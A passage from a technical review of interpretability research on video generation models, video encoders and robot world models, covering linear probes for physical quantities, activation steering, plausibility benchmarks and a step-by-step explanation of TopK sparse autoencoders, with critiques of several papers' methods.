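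Gravity also provides a test of whether the network combines frames, because it appears only as a change in velocity and a single frame can't reveal it. Each time slice of the compressed video covers about four frames, or eight as CogVideoX processes it. Probes on the clean version of one slice predicted gravity with an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, while probes on the activations at the same slice reached 0.41 to 0.81. Since one slice contains so little of the ball's path, the additional information must have come from other slices through attention. Kneifl and colleagues describe this as information that the model computes globally and stores locally, at the object.

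In the collision scene, tokens from before the impact also contained information about the speed after it. In Wan, probes on these tokens scored 80% as high as probes on tokens from after the impact. Attention in these models spans the whole clip, so earlier tokens have access to later ones, and the result isn't evidence that the model predicts the outcome of a collision.

### Moving the probes to new scenes

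A probe may rely on details of the scene it was fitted on. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues fitted probes on one scene and applied them to another that differed in only one way. They replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a soda can, the overhead camera with a side view, or two colliding balls with five.

With no adjustment, most of the disk probes still ordered the videos well and were wrong only in scale or offset, like the doubled speeds in the example above. Across all models and changes, the median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.896, but the median R² was 0.16, and 26 of 57 R² scores were negative. On the checkerboard floor, Wan's speed probe had a correlation of 0.94 but an R² of 0.42. The researchers then used ten labelled videos from each new scene to correct the scale and offset without changing the weights.

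Even with this correction, the median R² fell from 0.981 in the original scenes to 0.876 in the new ones for Wan, from 0.977 to 0.905 for CogVideoX, and from 0.842 to 0.295 for Open-Sora. Changing the camera reduced accuracy the most. Open-Sora's probes had looked nearly as good as the others for many quantities, and the difference became clear only in the new scenes. Probes that averaged over all tokens transferred well only to the soda can, where the background stayed the same.

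The correction is reasonable for testing whether the same direction in activation space encodes speed in both scenes. It is less reasonable if the probe is meant to measure speed on a robot, because the user would need labelled examples from every new setting or would have to accept readings that may be badly off.

### Steering the ball

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, Kneifl and colleagues pushed activations along the probe's direction during generation. They chose 52 random starting points from which each model normally generates a ball that rolls left. They rotated each token's activation about a quarter of the way towards the probe's direction for rightward motion, in one layer and for the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. A separate program tracked the ball in the finished video.

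The push turned the ball to the right in 45% of videos for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. Adding "right" to the text prompt turned it right in 30%, 2% and 4% of videos, respectively. As a negative control, the researchers pushed towards the left, and no ball turned right.

The negative control also shows how much the pushes damaged the videos. After a leftward push, the tracker still classified 77% of Wan's videos as rolling left, but only 50% of CogVideoX's and 33% of Open-Sora's. In the rest, it found no clear sideways motion, for instance because the ball's path was ambiguous or the video had degenerated. Zero flips is less reassuring when the tracker can't determine a direction in so many of the pushed videos.

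The paper also concludes that its readout direction both works in new scenes and steers the motion, but no single direction passed both tests. The probes that transferred to new scenes were fitted to pooled activations, with one set of weights shared by every token in the disk. Steering with a pooled direction made the video incoherent before the ball turned. The direction that did turn the ball came from a probe with separate weights for each token position. Such a probe can distinguish left from right by where the ball appears at each moment, so pushing along its direction may amount to drawing a ball on the right side of the later frames.

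Kneifl and colleagues list several limits of their study. They could steer only the direction of rolling, because their best probes for other quantities needed pooling. Some targets are hard to separate, such as momentum and kinetic energy, which correlate at 0.85 and both rise with mass. The activations come from real videos with added noise, whereas a model that generates a video passes through states of its own. The probes test whether a model represents the state of a scene, but not whether it represents the law that connects one state to the next.

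### Which models encode plausibility best

Other researchers have probed for whether an event is physically possible, and two papers from June 2026 seem to disagree about which models represent this best. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues compared encoders from the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families with LTX-Video, a diffusion transformer. VideoMAE is trained to fill in missing pixels, while V-JEPA is trained to predict encodings. The comparison used IntPhys 2 and 4,943 pairs of similar-looking videos from the Minimal Video Pairs benchmark, each pair containing one plausible and one implausible video.

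Besides linear probes, they trained "attentive" probes, which contain an attention layer and read all the tokens in sequence. The table gives the percentage of cases each model got entirely right with its best layer. A case in IntPhys 2 counts as right only if both possible clips score above both impossible ones, which would happen about 17% of the time with random scores. A pair counts as right only if the probe classifies both videos correctly, which would happen 25% of the time with random guessing.

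| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

V-JEPA leads on the pairs with the stronger probes, but LTX-Video leads on the pairs with linear probes, and VideoMAE leads on IntPhys 2 with attentive probes. Kneifl and colleagues' summary of this work as finding V-JEPA best is therefore only partly right. The IntPhys 2 scores are imprecise because the test set has only 51 scenes. VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 is about four scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs of the probe.

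In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues found that probes worked better on video diffusion models than on video encoders. They tested smaller versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video on the original IntPhys and on InfLevel, another benchmark of possible and impossible events. They ran each diffusion model's generation process backwards in 100 small steps, from the finished video to the noise that would have produced it, rather than adding random noise to the video, and recorded activations along the way. Linear probes classified each clip on its own as possible or impossible, where guessing gives 50%. Averaged over both benchmarks, Wan scored 81%, against 71% for the smaller of the two V-JEPA 2 encoders. All three diffusion models did better than all four encoders, two from V-JEPA 2 and two from VideoMAE.

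Much of this disagreement comes from the type of probe. With linear probes, the only kind Esmati and colleagues used, Punzo and colleagues also found that LTX-Video matched or beat the best encoders. It fell behind with attentive probes, which can combine information over time. The encoders may contain more of the relevant information than LTX-Video, but in a less direct form. An attentive probe might also do part of the physical reasoning itself, and Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that its greater capacity makes its gains hard to interpret.

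The papers also summarise results across layers differently. Esmati and colleagues averaged over all layers, which favours models whose signal appears early and lasts, while Punzo and colleagues took the best of four depths. Wan scored highest in Esmati and colleagues' paper, but Punzo and colleagues did not test it.

How noise is added to the video may also matter. When Esmati and colleagues reversed the process in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video with only a mild loss of quality, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They conclude that the physical signal depends on following the model's exact path, and that adding random noise directly moves the model off that path. Kneifl and colleagues added noise directly and still read speed and gravity with high accuracy, so this can't be a general rule, though it may still hold for plausibility.

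Esmati and colleagues found that probes on the compressed video performed at chance, and inferred that the transformer creates the signal. The arithmetic with n₁ and n₂ suggests another explanation for the object-permanence clips. The compressed video stores the counts before and after the screen in separate time slices, so a linear probe would do badly even if both counts were perfectly clear. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani found that plausibility becomes readable from Wan 2.1's clean compressed video after a single fixed nonlinear step, which supports this explanation.

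Ghorbani also questions the broader claim that diffusion models' activations contain more information about physics than their outputs do. At every denoising step, such a model computes an estimate of the finished result from the same activations that the probe reads, so the probe should be compared with that estimate. Ghorbani made this comparison in models that generate human movement from text, where he could calculate the physics of each estimate exactly. Once he had tuned all the readouts equally well, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. Early in denoising, one model's layers added about 0.08 in R², but this advantage faded as generation went on.

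The most useful result in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* may be that plausibility is easiest to read from different layers than those that matter most for generation. Esmati and colleagues added noise to the output of one layer at a time while the model generated a video, then ran the video back through the model and used their probes to measure how plausible it was. In Wan, which has 30 layers, the probes worked best at layer 22, but adding noise to layers 3 to 5 did the most harm. The early layers also mattered most in CogVideoX, while both the early and late layers did in LTX-Video.

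This is a good reason not to assume that a model computes physics where a probe's accuracy peaks. However, the measure is rough. Damage to an early layer passes through every later layer, so it may spoil the whole video, not just its physics. The probe used to assess physical plausibility was also trained on undamaged clips, so it could misclassify visual corruption as physical implausibility.

### Probes on robot models

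OpenVLA is a natural robot policy to probe first because its weights are public. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes linear probes on all 33 of OpenVLA's hidden layers, presumably the 32 layers of the language backbone plus their input. The probes are meant to detect object properties, relations between objects, and facts about the action, such as whether the robot has grasped something. The researchers expected the earlier layers to encode mainly the objects. They wanted to feed the results into a symbolic reasoning system that would monitor the robot as it worked.

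An accurate probe is enough for such monitoring. Showing that the policy itself computes these relations would require a comparison with the same probe on the output of OpenVLA's image encoder. That output may already encode the relations, because a single image shows whether a bowl is on a plate, and the encoder had learned from a great many images before it was trained on robot data.

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the difference between the encodings of two successive environment states from OpenVLA's activations. These probes did better than probes on the encodings alone, by a statistically significant margin. They conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model, and report hints that it develops during training.

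A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the action OpenVLA is about to take, which largely determines what happens next. If the policy is about to move the arm left, a probe that detects this can predict that the arm will be further left in the next state, even if the policy doesn't represent any consequences of the movement. A probe given only the current encoding and the chosen action would show how much of the change these two explain. Any improvement from adding the activations would be better evidence of a world model.

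World models are built to predict, so researchers can also test whether the quantities probes find help with prediction. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 15 million parameters from pixels alone. It encodes each frame as 192 numbers and, like V-JEPA 2-AC, plans by comparing predicted encodings with the encoding of a goal image. They compared it with PLDM, which also learns its encodings from scratch, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images.

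Their results show how much the choice of score matters. In Push-T, a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, linear probes on DINO-WM's encodings gave the highest correlation for the robot's position, 0.977, against 0.974 for LeWorldModel. But DINO-WM had by far the largest squared error, 1.888 against LeWorldModel's 0.052. LeWorldModel's two figures imply that the true positions had a variance of about one, so always guessing the mean would give an error of about one, which is lower than DINO-WM's. As with the soda can and the checkerboard, the probe's predictions tracked the quantity but had the wrong scale or offset.

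Velocity is a harder test for models that encode one frame at a time. When a robot arm moved a cube, a linear probe on LeWorldModel predicted the arm's joint velocities with a correlation of 0.10, about what one would expect from a still picture. The correlation was 0.76 with DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues credit DINO-WM's pretraining, but pretraining can't recover motion that a picture doesn't show. If the probe received a single frame, it more likely benefited from how the data was generated. A scripted routine moved the arm, so the arm's pose may often have indicated how fast it was moving.

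The clearest warning comes from TwoRoom, a simple task in which a dot must pass through a door to reach a target in the next room. Maes and colleagues probed for the dot's position, and *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) lists how often each model reached the target.

| Model | Correlation, linear probe | Correlation, nonlinear probe | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.824 | 0.999 | 100% |
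| PLDM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 97% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.996 | 1.000 | 87% |

Probes recover position as well from LeWorldModel's encodings as from PLDM's, but LeWorldModel plans less well. DINO-WM has the worst linear probe score, yet it never failed at planning. Maes and colleagues infer that LeWorldModel's encodings are informative enough and that the problem lies in its predictions or in the planning procedure. They also suggest that the cause is a term in its training objective, which spreads the encodings evenly in all 192 directions to stop the model from giving every frame the same encoding. This term may work poorly in such a simple world.

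The two explanations are compatible because a probe can use just the directions that carry position and ignore the rest, while the planner measures distance across all 192 numbers in the encoding. If the encodings were spread evenly across all directions and the dot's two coordinates took up two of them, position would account for only about 1% of the average squared distance between encodings. The planner's choices would then depend mostly on whatever the other 190 directions contained.

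*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind when LeWorldModel controlled the arm with the cube. In one failed attempt, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal, while another candidate would have brought it within 1.5 cm. The fault was in the encoding. When the researchers encoded the actual outcomes, the worse one was closer to the encoded goal, at a distance of 207 against 345. In another attempt, the fault was in the prediction. The encoded outcomes were ranked correctly, at 227 for the worse and 81 for the better, but the model predicted 3 for the worse and 55 for the better, so it chose the worse plan.

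Zeng and colleagues then retrained the model with five extra objectives. One trains a small readout to recover true positions from the encodings, which in effect makes a probe's accuracy part of the training goal. Adding that objective alone raised average success over four tasks only from 79.9% to 81.8%, with gains on two tasks and losses on the other two. Adding all five raised it to 86.5%. Even then, better encodings did not always lead to better planning. On a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, the share of comparisons in which the encodings put physical states in the wrong order fell from 48% to 33%, but the success rate stayed at 82%.

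## Locating where motion is computed and what form it takes

A good probe score at one layer shows that velocity is readable there, but not where it first became readable or how the activations encode it. In a July 2026 ICML paper, Joseph and colleagues studied both questions in two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2.

Joseph and colleagues also conclude that the encoders do not represent motion the way a physics engine does. A physics engine is the part of a video game that stores every object's position and velocity and updates them step by step. With this conclusion, they take a side in an old debate among psychologists, some of whom think people understand physical events by running something like a physics engine, while others think people rely on a collection of rules of thumb.

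### Probing every layer

To find where a model computes motion, researchers fit the same type of probe separately at every layer and compare the scores. Joseph and colleagues used both attentive probes and linear probes on pooled activations.

Probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. About one third of the way through the network, accuracy rises to between 85% and 95% within a few layers. Joseph and colleagues call this stretch the Physics Emergence Zone. It lies at the same relative depth in three sizes of V-JEPA 2, and it appears in all three IntPhys blocks. Accuracy is highest in the middle third of the network and then declines towards the output. Accuracy rises similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions.

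The researchers ran the same analysis on other tasks to check whether the rise appears in all of them. It appeared when the task was to detect whether a video's frames had been shuffled, but not when it was to count objects, classify ImageNet photographs or classify short videos of everyday actions. Tasks that depend on the order of events across the whole clip therefore seem to share the pattern.

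The zone is where plausibility becomes readable without much further computation. Despite its name, it comes after the information first enters the network. In another experiment, Joseph and colleagues trained a new V-JEPA predictor on each layer's output and tested whether its prediction errors identified the impossible clips. Predictors trained on the middle layers worked best, but one trained on the first layer also did well, even though simple probes had failed there.

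Probe accuracy also depends on how hard the videos are. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) fitted linear probes for plausibility on the harder IntPhys 2. The probes scored 58% on V-JEPA 2's Giant version and 49% on VideoMAE-v2's. Probes on the same V-JEPA 2 model were 98% accurate at identifying which of four colour and brightness versions of a clip the model was given.

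### Speed comes before direction

Velocity can be written in Cartesian form, as a sideways component v_x and an upward component v_y, or in polar form, as a speed r and a direction θ, where v_x = r cos θ and v_y = r sin θ. A ball that moves 3 pixels right and 4 pixels up per frame has a speed of 5 pixels per frame and a direction of about 53°.

To find out which form the encoders use, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 overhead clips of a single ball, with seven starting points for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. Their direction probes predicted sin θ and cos θ because the angle jumps from 359° to 0° when the direction hardly changes. Speed was readable from the earliest layers. Direction and the Cartesian components became reliably readable only in the zone.

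A likely reason is that a fast ball changes more of the picture between frames than a slow one, whatever its direction, so a probe can estimate speed by adding up local changes. The early layers also contain direction signals, but each is tied to its own place in the frame. A direction probe fitted on tokens from one half of the frame and tested on the other half began to work well only at the zone. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, single tokens abruptly became informative about direction between layers 7 and 8.

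A calculation supports the claim that the code is at least partly polar. If the activations contained only v_x and v_y, a linear probe would score zero for speed on this dataset, because any weighted sum of the two components gives opposite values for balls moving in opposite directions at the same speed. Its R² for direction could be no higher than the square of the mean speed divided by the mean squared speed, which is 16/20, or 0.80, for speeds of 1 to 7 m/s. The probes reached 0.97 for direction, so direction must be available in a form that does not simply grow with speed.

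Probes could have used the ball's position as a shortcut to its direction. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes a test in which an object's position at the first time step was enough to work out its direction. Probes on SigLIP, an image encoder, scored 97.4% on it, almost as high as the 98.8% for V-JEPA. Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing starting points at random for every combination of direction and speed. The ball's average position over the clip still carries some information about direction, since balls that roll right end up further right, but a probe using only this average would have an R² of about 0.34.

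Their result for acceleration is much less convincing. If the encoder computed acceleration from changes in velocity, as a physics engine might, velocity should become readable first. Joseph and colleagues found acceleration readable just as early and concluded that the encoder doesn't need velocity as an intermediate step. But every ball in their 280 acceleration clips starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate, so its speed at any moment is its acceleration times the elapsed time. A probe can therefore score perfectly on acceleration by reading speed. Clips with different starting speeds would separate the two.

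The zone also appeared for direction in CLEVRER, a dataset of colliding objects, but the scores were far lower than for a single ball on an empty floor, which is a very easy case. The plots of velocity for individual objects only go up to an R² of about 0.35.

### The angle between direction and plausibility

Direction of motion and plausibility become readable at the same depth, so the network might use one to compute the other. Joseph and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the subspaces that the two kinds of probe read from. A subspace, such as a line or a plane, is the set of all combinations of some chosen vectors.

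Two lines on a sheet of paper, one pointing east and the other at 60° to it, are one-dimensional subspaces with a principal angle of 60° between them. A step of length 1 along the slanted line covers a distance of cos 60° = 0.5 along the eastward one. The square of this, 0.25, is the overlap, the share of one line that the other captures. If the lines were at right angles, the overlap would be zero. For larger subspaces, the first principal angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is between the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on. These angles can be averaged.

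In V-JEPA 2 Large, the average angle between the direction and plausibility subspaces was about 69° at the zone, and the direction subspace captured 7–13% of the plausibility subspace in most layers from there on. For the speed subspace, the angle was about 81° and the share captured was no more than 3%. Joseph and colleagues describe the subspaces as nearly orthogonal and say that this rules out reuse.

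The measured overlap is close to what chance predicts. Activations in this model have 1,024 dimensions, and a random subspace with k dimensions captures on average k/1,024 of any other. At layer 8 the direction subspace had 136 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3%, and the measured value was 12.9%. An overlap of 13.3% corresponds to an angle of about 69°, so the angle also matches chance. Speed is further away only because its subspace is smaller, at 28 dimensions. Joseph and colleagues report the match with chance themselves, and it supports only the conclusion that the two sets of probe weights have no more in common than two arbitrary sets would.

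Probe subspaces sometimes look related. Hristov and colleagues built a four-dimensional subspace from changes in colour and brightness. At the end of V-JEPA 2 Giant, it captured about 6% of the difference between possible and impossible clips, compared with the 0.28% expected from a random subspace of the same size.

Still, the network could use direction to compute plausibility even if the two are represented in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A program could compare a ball's direction before and after it passes behind a screen, then store whether they match in a separate variable. That variable would depend entirely on the two directions, and a network could likewise store the result orthogonally to the direction subspace. A better test would be to erase direction from the activations around layer 8 and see whether plausibility becomes harder to decode from later layers.

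The comparison also mixes two kinds of video, since the direction probes were fitted to balls seen from above and the plausibility probes to IntPhys scenes. If the encoder represents direction a little differently in those scenes, the comparison would miss any reuse. Comparing direction subspaces fitted to two different datasets would show how much overlap to expect when the quantity is the same. Some IntPhys violations, such as a cube turning into a cone, can also be detected without knowing the object's direction of motion.

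### Cutting off attention to nearby tokens

Joseph and colleagues argue that direction and plausibility share a mechanism even though they don't share a subspace. In the zone, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) start to draw mostly on tokens that are close in space and time, while others still draw on tokens from across the clip. To test whether the nearby tokens matter, the researchers zeroed the attention weights on them in the zone's layers and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate.

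Distances in the table are in patches and time steps. A clip has 14 × 14 patches at each of 8 time steps, or 1,568 tokens in total.

| Tokens cut off | Direction, R² | Plausibility, % correct | ImageNet, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
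| 3 patches and 1 time step combined | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| 7 patches and 3 time steps combined | below 0 | 56.4 | 29.7 |

Removing 3 patches or 1 time step alone barely affects the R² for direction, but removing both lowers it from 0.97 to 0.14. ImageNet accuracy hardly changes, so the drop doesn't come from general damage to the network. This is good evidence that the encoder gets direction by comparing tokens that are close in either space or time, since either kind can substitute for the other.

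The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker, because different cuts impair the two tasks. Removing three time steps reduces plausibility to chance but leaves direction at 0.83. The combined cut of 3 patches and 1 time step nearly eliminates performance on direction, but plausibility stays at 62%, about the same as when 7 patches are removed. If both tasks depended on the same few heads in the same way, we would expect the same cuts to impair both.

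The cuts are also large. If the combined condition removes everything that is near in either space or time, a token in the middle of the clip loses nearly half of the tokens it could attend to. There is no control that removes equally many distant tokens. ImageNet is a lenient check on the effect of such large cuts, because a still image presumably looks the same at every time step, so the network can recover the lost information from another step.

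### A ring, repeated many times

For direction, the researchers also looked at individual neurons in the layers that transform each token separately. They modelled each neuron's activity y as

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

The angle at which this curve peaks is the neuron's preferred direction. For example, a neuron with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1 is most active when the ball moves up and least active when it moves down. At layer 8, the curve fits many neurons well, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. Plotting β₁ against β₂ for these neurons produces a ring. At layer 0 the pattern is disorganised, and Joseph and colleagues found no ring for speed. They compare the direction-tuned neurons with neurons in the visual cortex of primates, which also have preferred directions.

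Fitting the curve separately for each patch and frame complicates the interpretation. A patch near the right edge mostly contains the ball when the ball has rolled right, so a neuron that only detects the ball would appear tuned to rightward motion there. The same would happen at layer 0, though, where no orderly ring was seen.

The ring of directions fits in a plane, but changing only those two dimensions did not change the direction that a probe decoded. To find how many dimensions carry direction, Joseph and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, deleted from the activations everything along its weights, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. They counted about 40 to 50 features for direction in the zone and about 20 for plausibility. For direction, accuracy rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern from one round to the next, which they interpret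 as a sign that sine and cosine components are stored in pairs.

So direction is stored redundantly, but the exact count doesn't mean much. Suppose a quantity lay along a single direction in activation space, and the first probe, fitted to limited data, missed it by 30°. Deleting the probe's direction would leave sin 30°, or half, of the signal for the next probe to find. The count also depends on the setup. At layer 8, one analysis in the paper needed 68 probes before performance fell to the stopping threshold, while another, fitted to fewer videos, needed 25. The paper lists 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers, which looks more like a limit in the procedure than a measurement.

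### Why steering one direction fails

Joseph and colleagues then tried to change the direction of motion in the activations at layer 8. They took clips of balls moving in all eight directions and changed only the activations' coordinates within the direction subspace, calculating new ones so that all the probes would output the same target angle. The average error was more than 80° when they steered with a single probe and less than 0.5° when they used all of them.

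Redundancy explains the difference. Suppose the activations hold 20 copies of the direction, all indicating 0°, and a probe averages them. Changing one copy to 90° moves the average to only about 3°. Changing ten moves it to 45°, and it reaches 90° only when all 20 have changed. Pushing one copy much harder would also move the average further, but this procedure moves each coordinate only as far as its own probe requires. The finding that steering needs dozens of dimensions therefore applies to moderate pushes.

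The figure of 0.5° is close to guaranteed, because the procedure solves for activations that make the probes output the target and then measures the result with the same probes. A fairer test in the paper's appendix builds the steering from one set of videos and trains a separate probe on another. With 20 steering probes, this separate probe was off by 11.9° on average, compared with 82.9° before steering. Its normal error on unsteered clips was 4.9°. With one to five steering probes, the error stayed above 50°. So a separate probe also detects the steering's effect, but the steering is less precise than the main text suggests.

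But even the independent probe reads layer 8, the layer that was edited, so the measurement doesn't involve any later layers. The result shows that a linear probe decodes the edited activations as those of a ball moving towards the target, but not that the model would now predict the ball going there.

V-JEPA 2's predictor makes this testable. One could steer the encoding of the first few frames, run the remaining layers, and have the predictor predict the encodings of the later frames. If the steering worked, these should move closer to the encodings of a real clip in which the ball takes the new path. The steered video generators in the previous section sometimes passed a rough test of this kind.

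### Steering VideoMAE towards "impossible"

The same problem is more serious in a follow-up, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, May 2026). Alam steered plausibility in VideoMAE-base, a smaller and older encoder with 12 layers. The steering direction, called a concept activation vector, is the weight vector of a linear probe scaled to length one. Alam took it from a plausibility probe at layer 5 and added a multiple of it to every token.

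Before steering, the probe classified about 75% of the 72 test videos as impossible, although only half were. With a multiple of +5, it rated all of them as almost certainly impossible, and with −5 it rated all of them as almost certainly possible. Steering therefore changed the classification of about 25% of the videos at +5 and about 75% at −5.

This outcome follows from the algebra. The probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the average activation. Adding αw/‖w‖ to every token raises every video's score by α‖w‖, so a large enough α pushes all the scores past the threshold. The same would happen with a probe trained on floor colour or on random labels.

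Alam's layer control doesn't help locate the effect either. Adding the vector at layers 0 to 5 flipped 25% of the verdicts, and adding it at layers 6 to 11 flipped none, so Alam concludes that the effect is localised in the Physics Emergence Zone and earlier. But the probe that judged success was at layer 5, which the network computes before layer 6, so the later additions could not have changed the verdicts.

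The obvious control would be to steer with a random vector of the same length. Alam reports only the angle between the plausibility vector and one random vector, 85°, and takes the difference from 90° as a sign of meaningful structure. But the angle to a random vector has the same distribution for any starting vector, so it can't reveal structure.

The probe was about as accurate at layer 0 (69.8%) as at layer 5 (70.1%), which agrees with Joseph and colleagues' finding that small VideoMAE-v2 models lack a clear zone. But the flat accuracy may also come from how Alam split the data. If one of a scene's two possible clips is in the test set and its other three clips are in the training set, two of those three are labelled "impossible", so a probe that identifies clips by scene will predict the wrong label. Such a probe scores below 50%. Alam did find probes with accuracy below 50% and reversed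 their predictions, so an accuracy of 30% would be reported as 70%. Alam balanced the labels across the splits but does not mention keeping each scene's clips in the same split.

Repeatedly removing probe directions brought accuracy near chance after two or three rounds, compared with about 20 in Joseph and colleagues' larger models, but a probe that starts at 70% has less accuracy to lose. Alam also fitted a separate vector to each IntPhys block and found angles of 76° to 86° between them. Alam presents this as a sign that the model separates different physical principles. However, two random directions in 768 dimensions usually lie within about 4° of a right angle, so the two angles of about 76° suggest that those pairs of vectors overlap.

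### What the model itself predicts

Because V-JEPA 2 makes predictions, researchers can also test it without probes by measuring its prediction error when something impossible happens. Hristov and colleagues rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In both settings, the sphere either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling, so each setting has one possible and one impossible outcome. V-JEPA 2 Giant received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the encodings of the rest.

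The model's error seems to depend on the sphere's path, whether or not that path is physically possible. Its average error was higher when the sphere stopped than when it fell, both over the opening and over the platform. Over the opening, this is consistent with physical understanding, because a sphere can't stop in mid-air. Over the platform, however, stopping is normal and falling means passing through solid material.

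The researchers then chose an error threshold on separate scenes and used it to flag impossible clips. Its accuracy was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% over the platform, for an average of 53.9%. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip in which a sphere landed on the platform.

They also checked whether distances between encodings helped explain the size of these errors. Adding the distances from the encoder's last layer to a regression on the experimental conditions and simple visual statistics raised R² only from 0.771 to 0.774. This result doesn't refute the high probe scores on IntPhys, which uses different scenes, but it is a reason not to assume that V-JEPA 2's predictions depend on the plausibility signal that probes find.

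### Is it a physics engine?

Joseph and colleagues report evidence against five properties they would expect of an encoder that worked like a physics engine. Such an encoder would derive acceleration from velocity, store velocity in Cartesian form, reuse it across tasks, keep it in a few dimensions, and store it separately for each object.

The evidence about acceleration and reuse has the gaps described above. The polar code is real, but a physics engine could also store velocity as speed and heading. Redundant storage is the better-supported finding. It makes the representation harder to edit, but a program can keep 20 copies of a number and still use it.

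Joseph and colleagues found that after the zone, direction can be read from tokens all over the frame, not only those on the ball. By contrast, the diffusion transformers in the previous section kept information about motion mostly at the object. But with only one ball in the scene, the encoder doesn't have to keep the directions of different objects separate. A scene with two balls rolling in different directions would be more informative, and the low scores on CLEVRER suggest that the answer for such scenes is not simple.

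More importantly, a physics engine is defined by the rule that turns one state into the next, and none of these experiments looked for such a rule. They give good reason to doubt that V-JEPA 2 has a list of velocities that someone could look up and edit, but whether it computes motion by such a rule is still unknown.

It is also unclear whether other kinds of model have the same zone. Joseph and colleagues limit their claims to encoders trained by filling in masked video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reproduces the early rise in V-JEPA 2 and calls the pattern a general property of video models, because plausibility was also most readable at intermediate depth in three diffusion transformers. But in Wan the best layer was nearly three quarters of the way through, which is only loosely similar to a sharp rise at one third.

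Many robot world models, including LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC, encode one frame at a time, so only the predictor can compute motion. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that when such a model is trained to predict the next frame's encoding, its target never contains velocity. The paper's remedy is to encode pose and motion separately, which also improved planning.

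## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

The probes in the previous sections started from a label, such as a ball's speed or direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It also addresses superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has numbers, so each number in its activation mixes several quantities. If only a few of those quantities are present at any moment, the SAE can separate them by learning a long list of directions and using only a few at a time.

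### The TopK autoencoder, step by step

Swann and colleagues used a common design, the TopK autoencoder. It begins by normalising the activation x. It subtracts a learned offset b, which starts at a central point of the training activations, then subtracts the average μ of the resulting numbers, and divides by the length of what remains:

x̃ = (x − b − μ) / ‖x − b − μ‖

Skipping this step can ruin the dictionary. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that when π0.5 ran on a physical robot, a single offset shared by all activation vectors made up 88–95% of their length. No setting gave the sparsity they wanted until they subtracted this offset.

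Next, the encoder multiplies x̃ by a matrix that gives every feature a score. The autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero, along with any negative score among the k:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x̃))

The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix, W_dec, whose unit-length columns are the features' directions. Undoing the normalisation then gives the reconstruction x̂.

For example, an activation might be three numbers, x = (2, 1, 0.1), and the dictionary might have five features. This example leaves out the normalisation. Each score below is the dot product of x with the feature's direction. A real encoder starts from a scaled version of this rule, and training then adjusts it.

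| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.68 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.12 |

With k = 2, only features 1 and 2 remain, and the decoder computes 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (2, 1, 0). The squared error is 0.01. If feature 1 stands for a closing gripper and feature 2 for a bowl in view, the first number in x gets 1.2 from the gripper and 0.8 from the bowl. The two feature values keep these contributions separate, whereas the number alone gives only their sum.

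Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a smaller term for dead features:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²/C + (1/32) · ‖e − ê‖²/C

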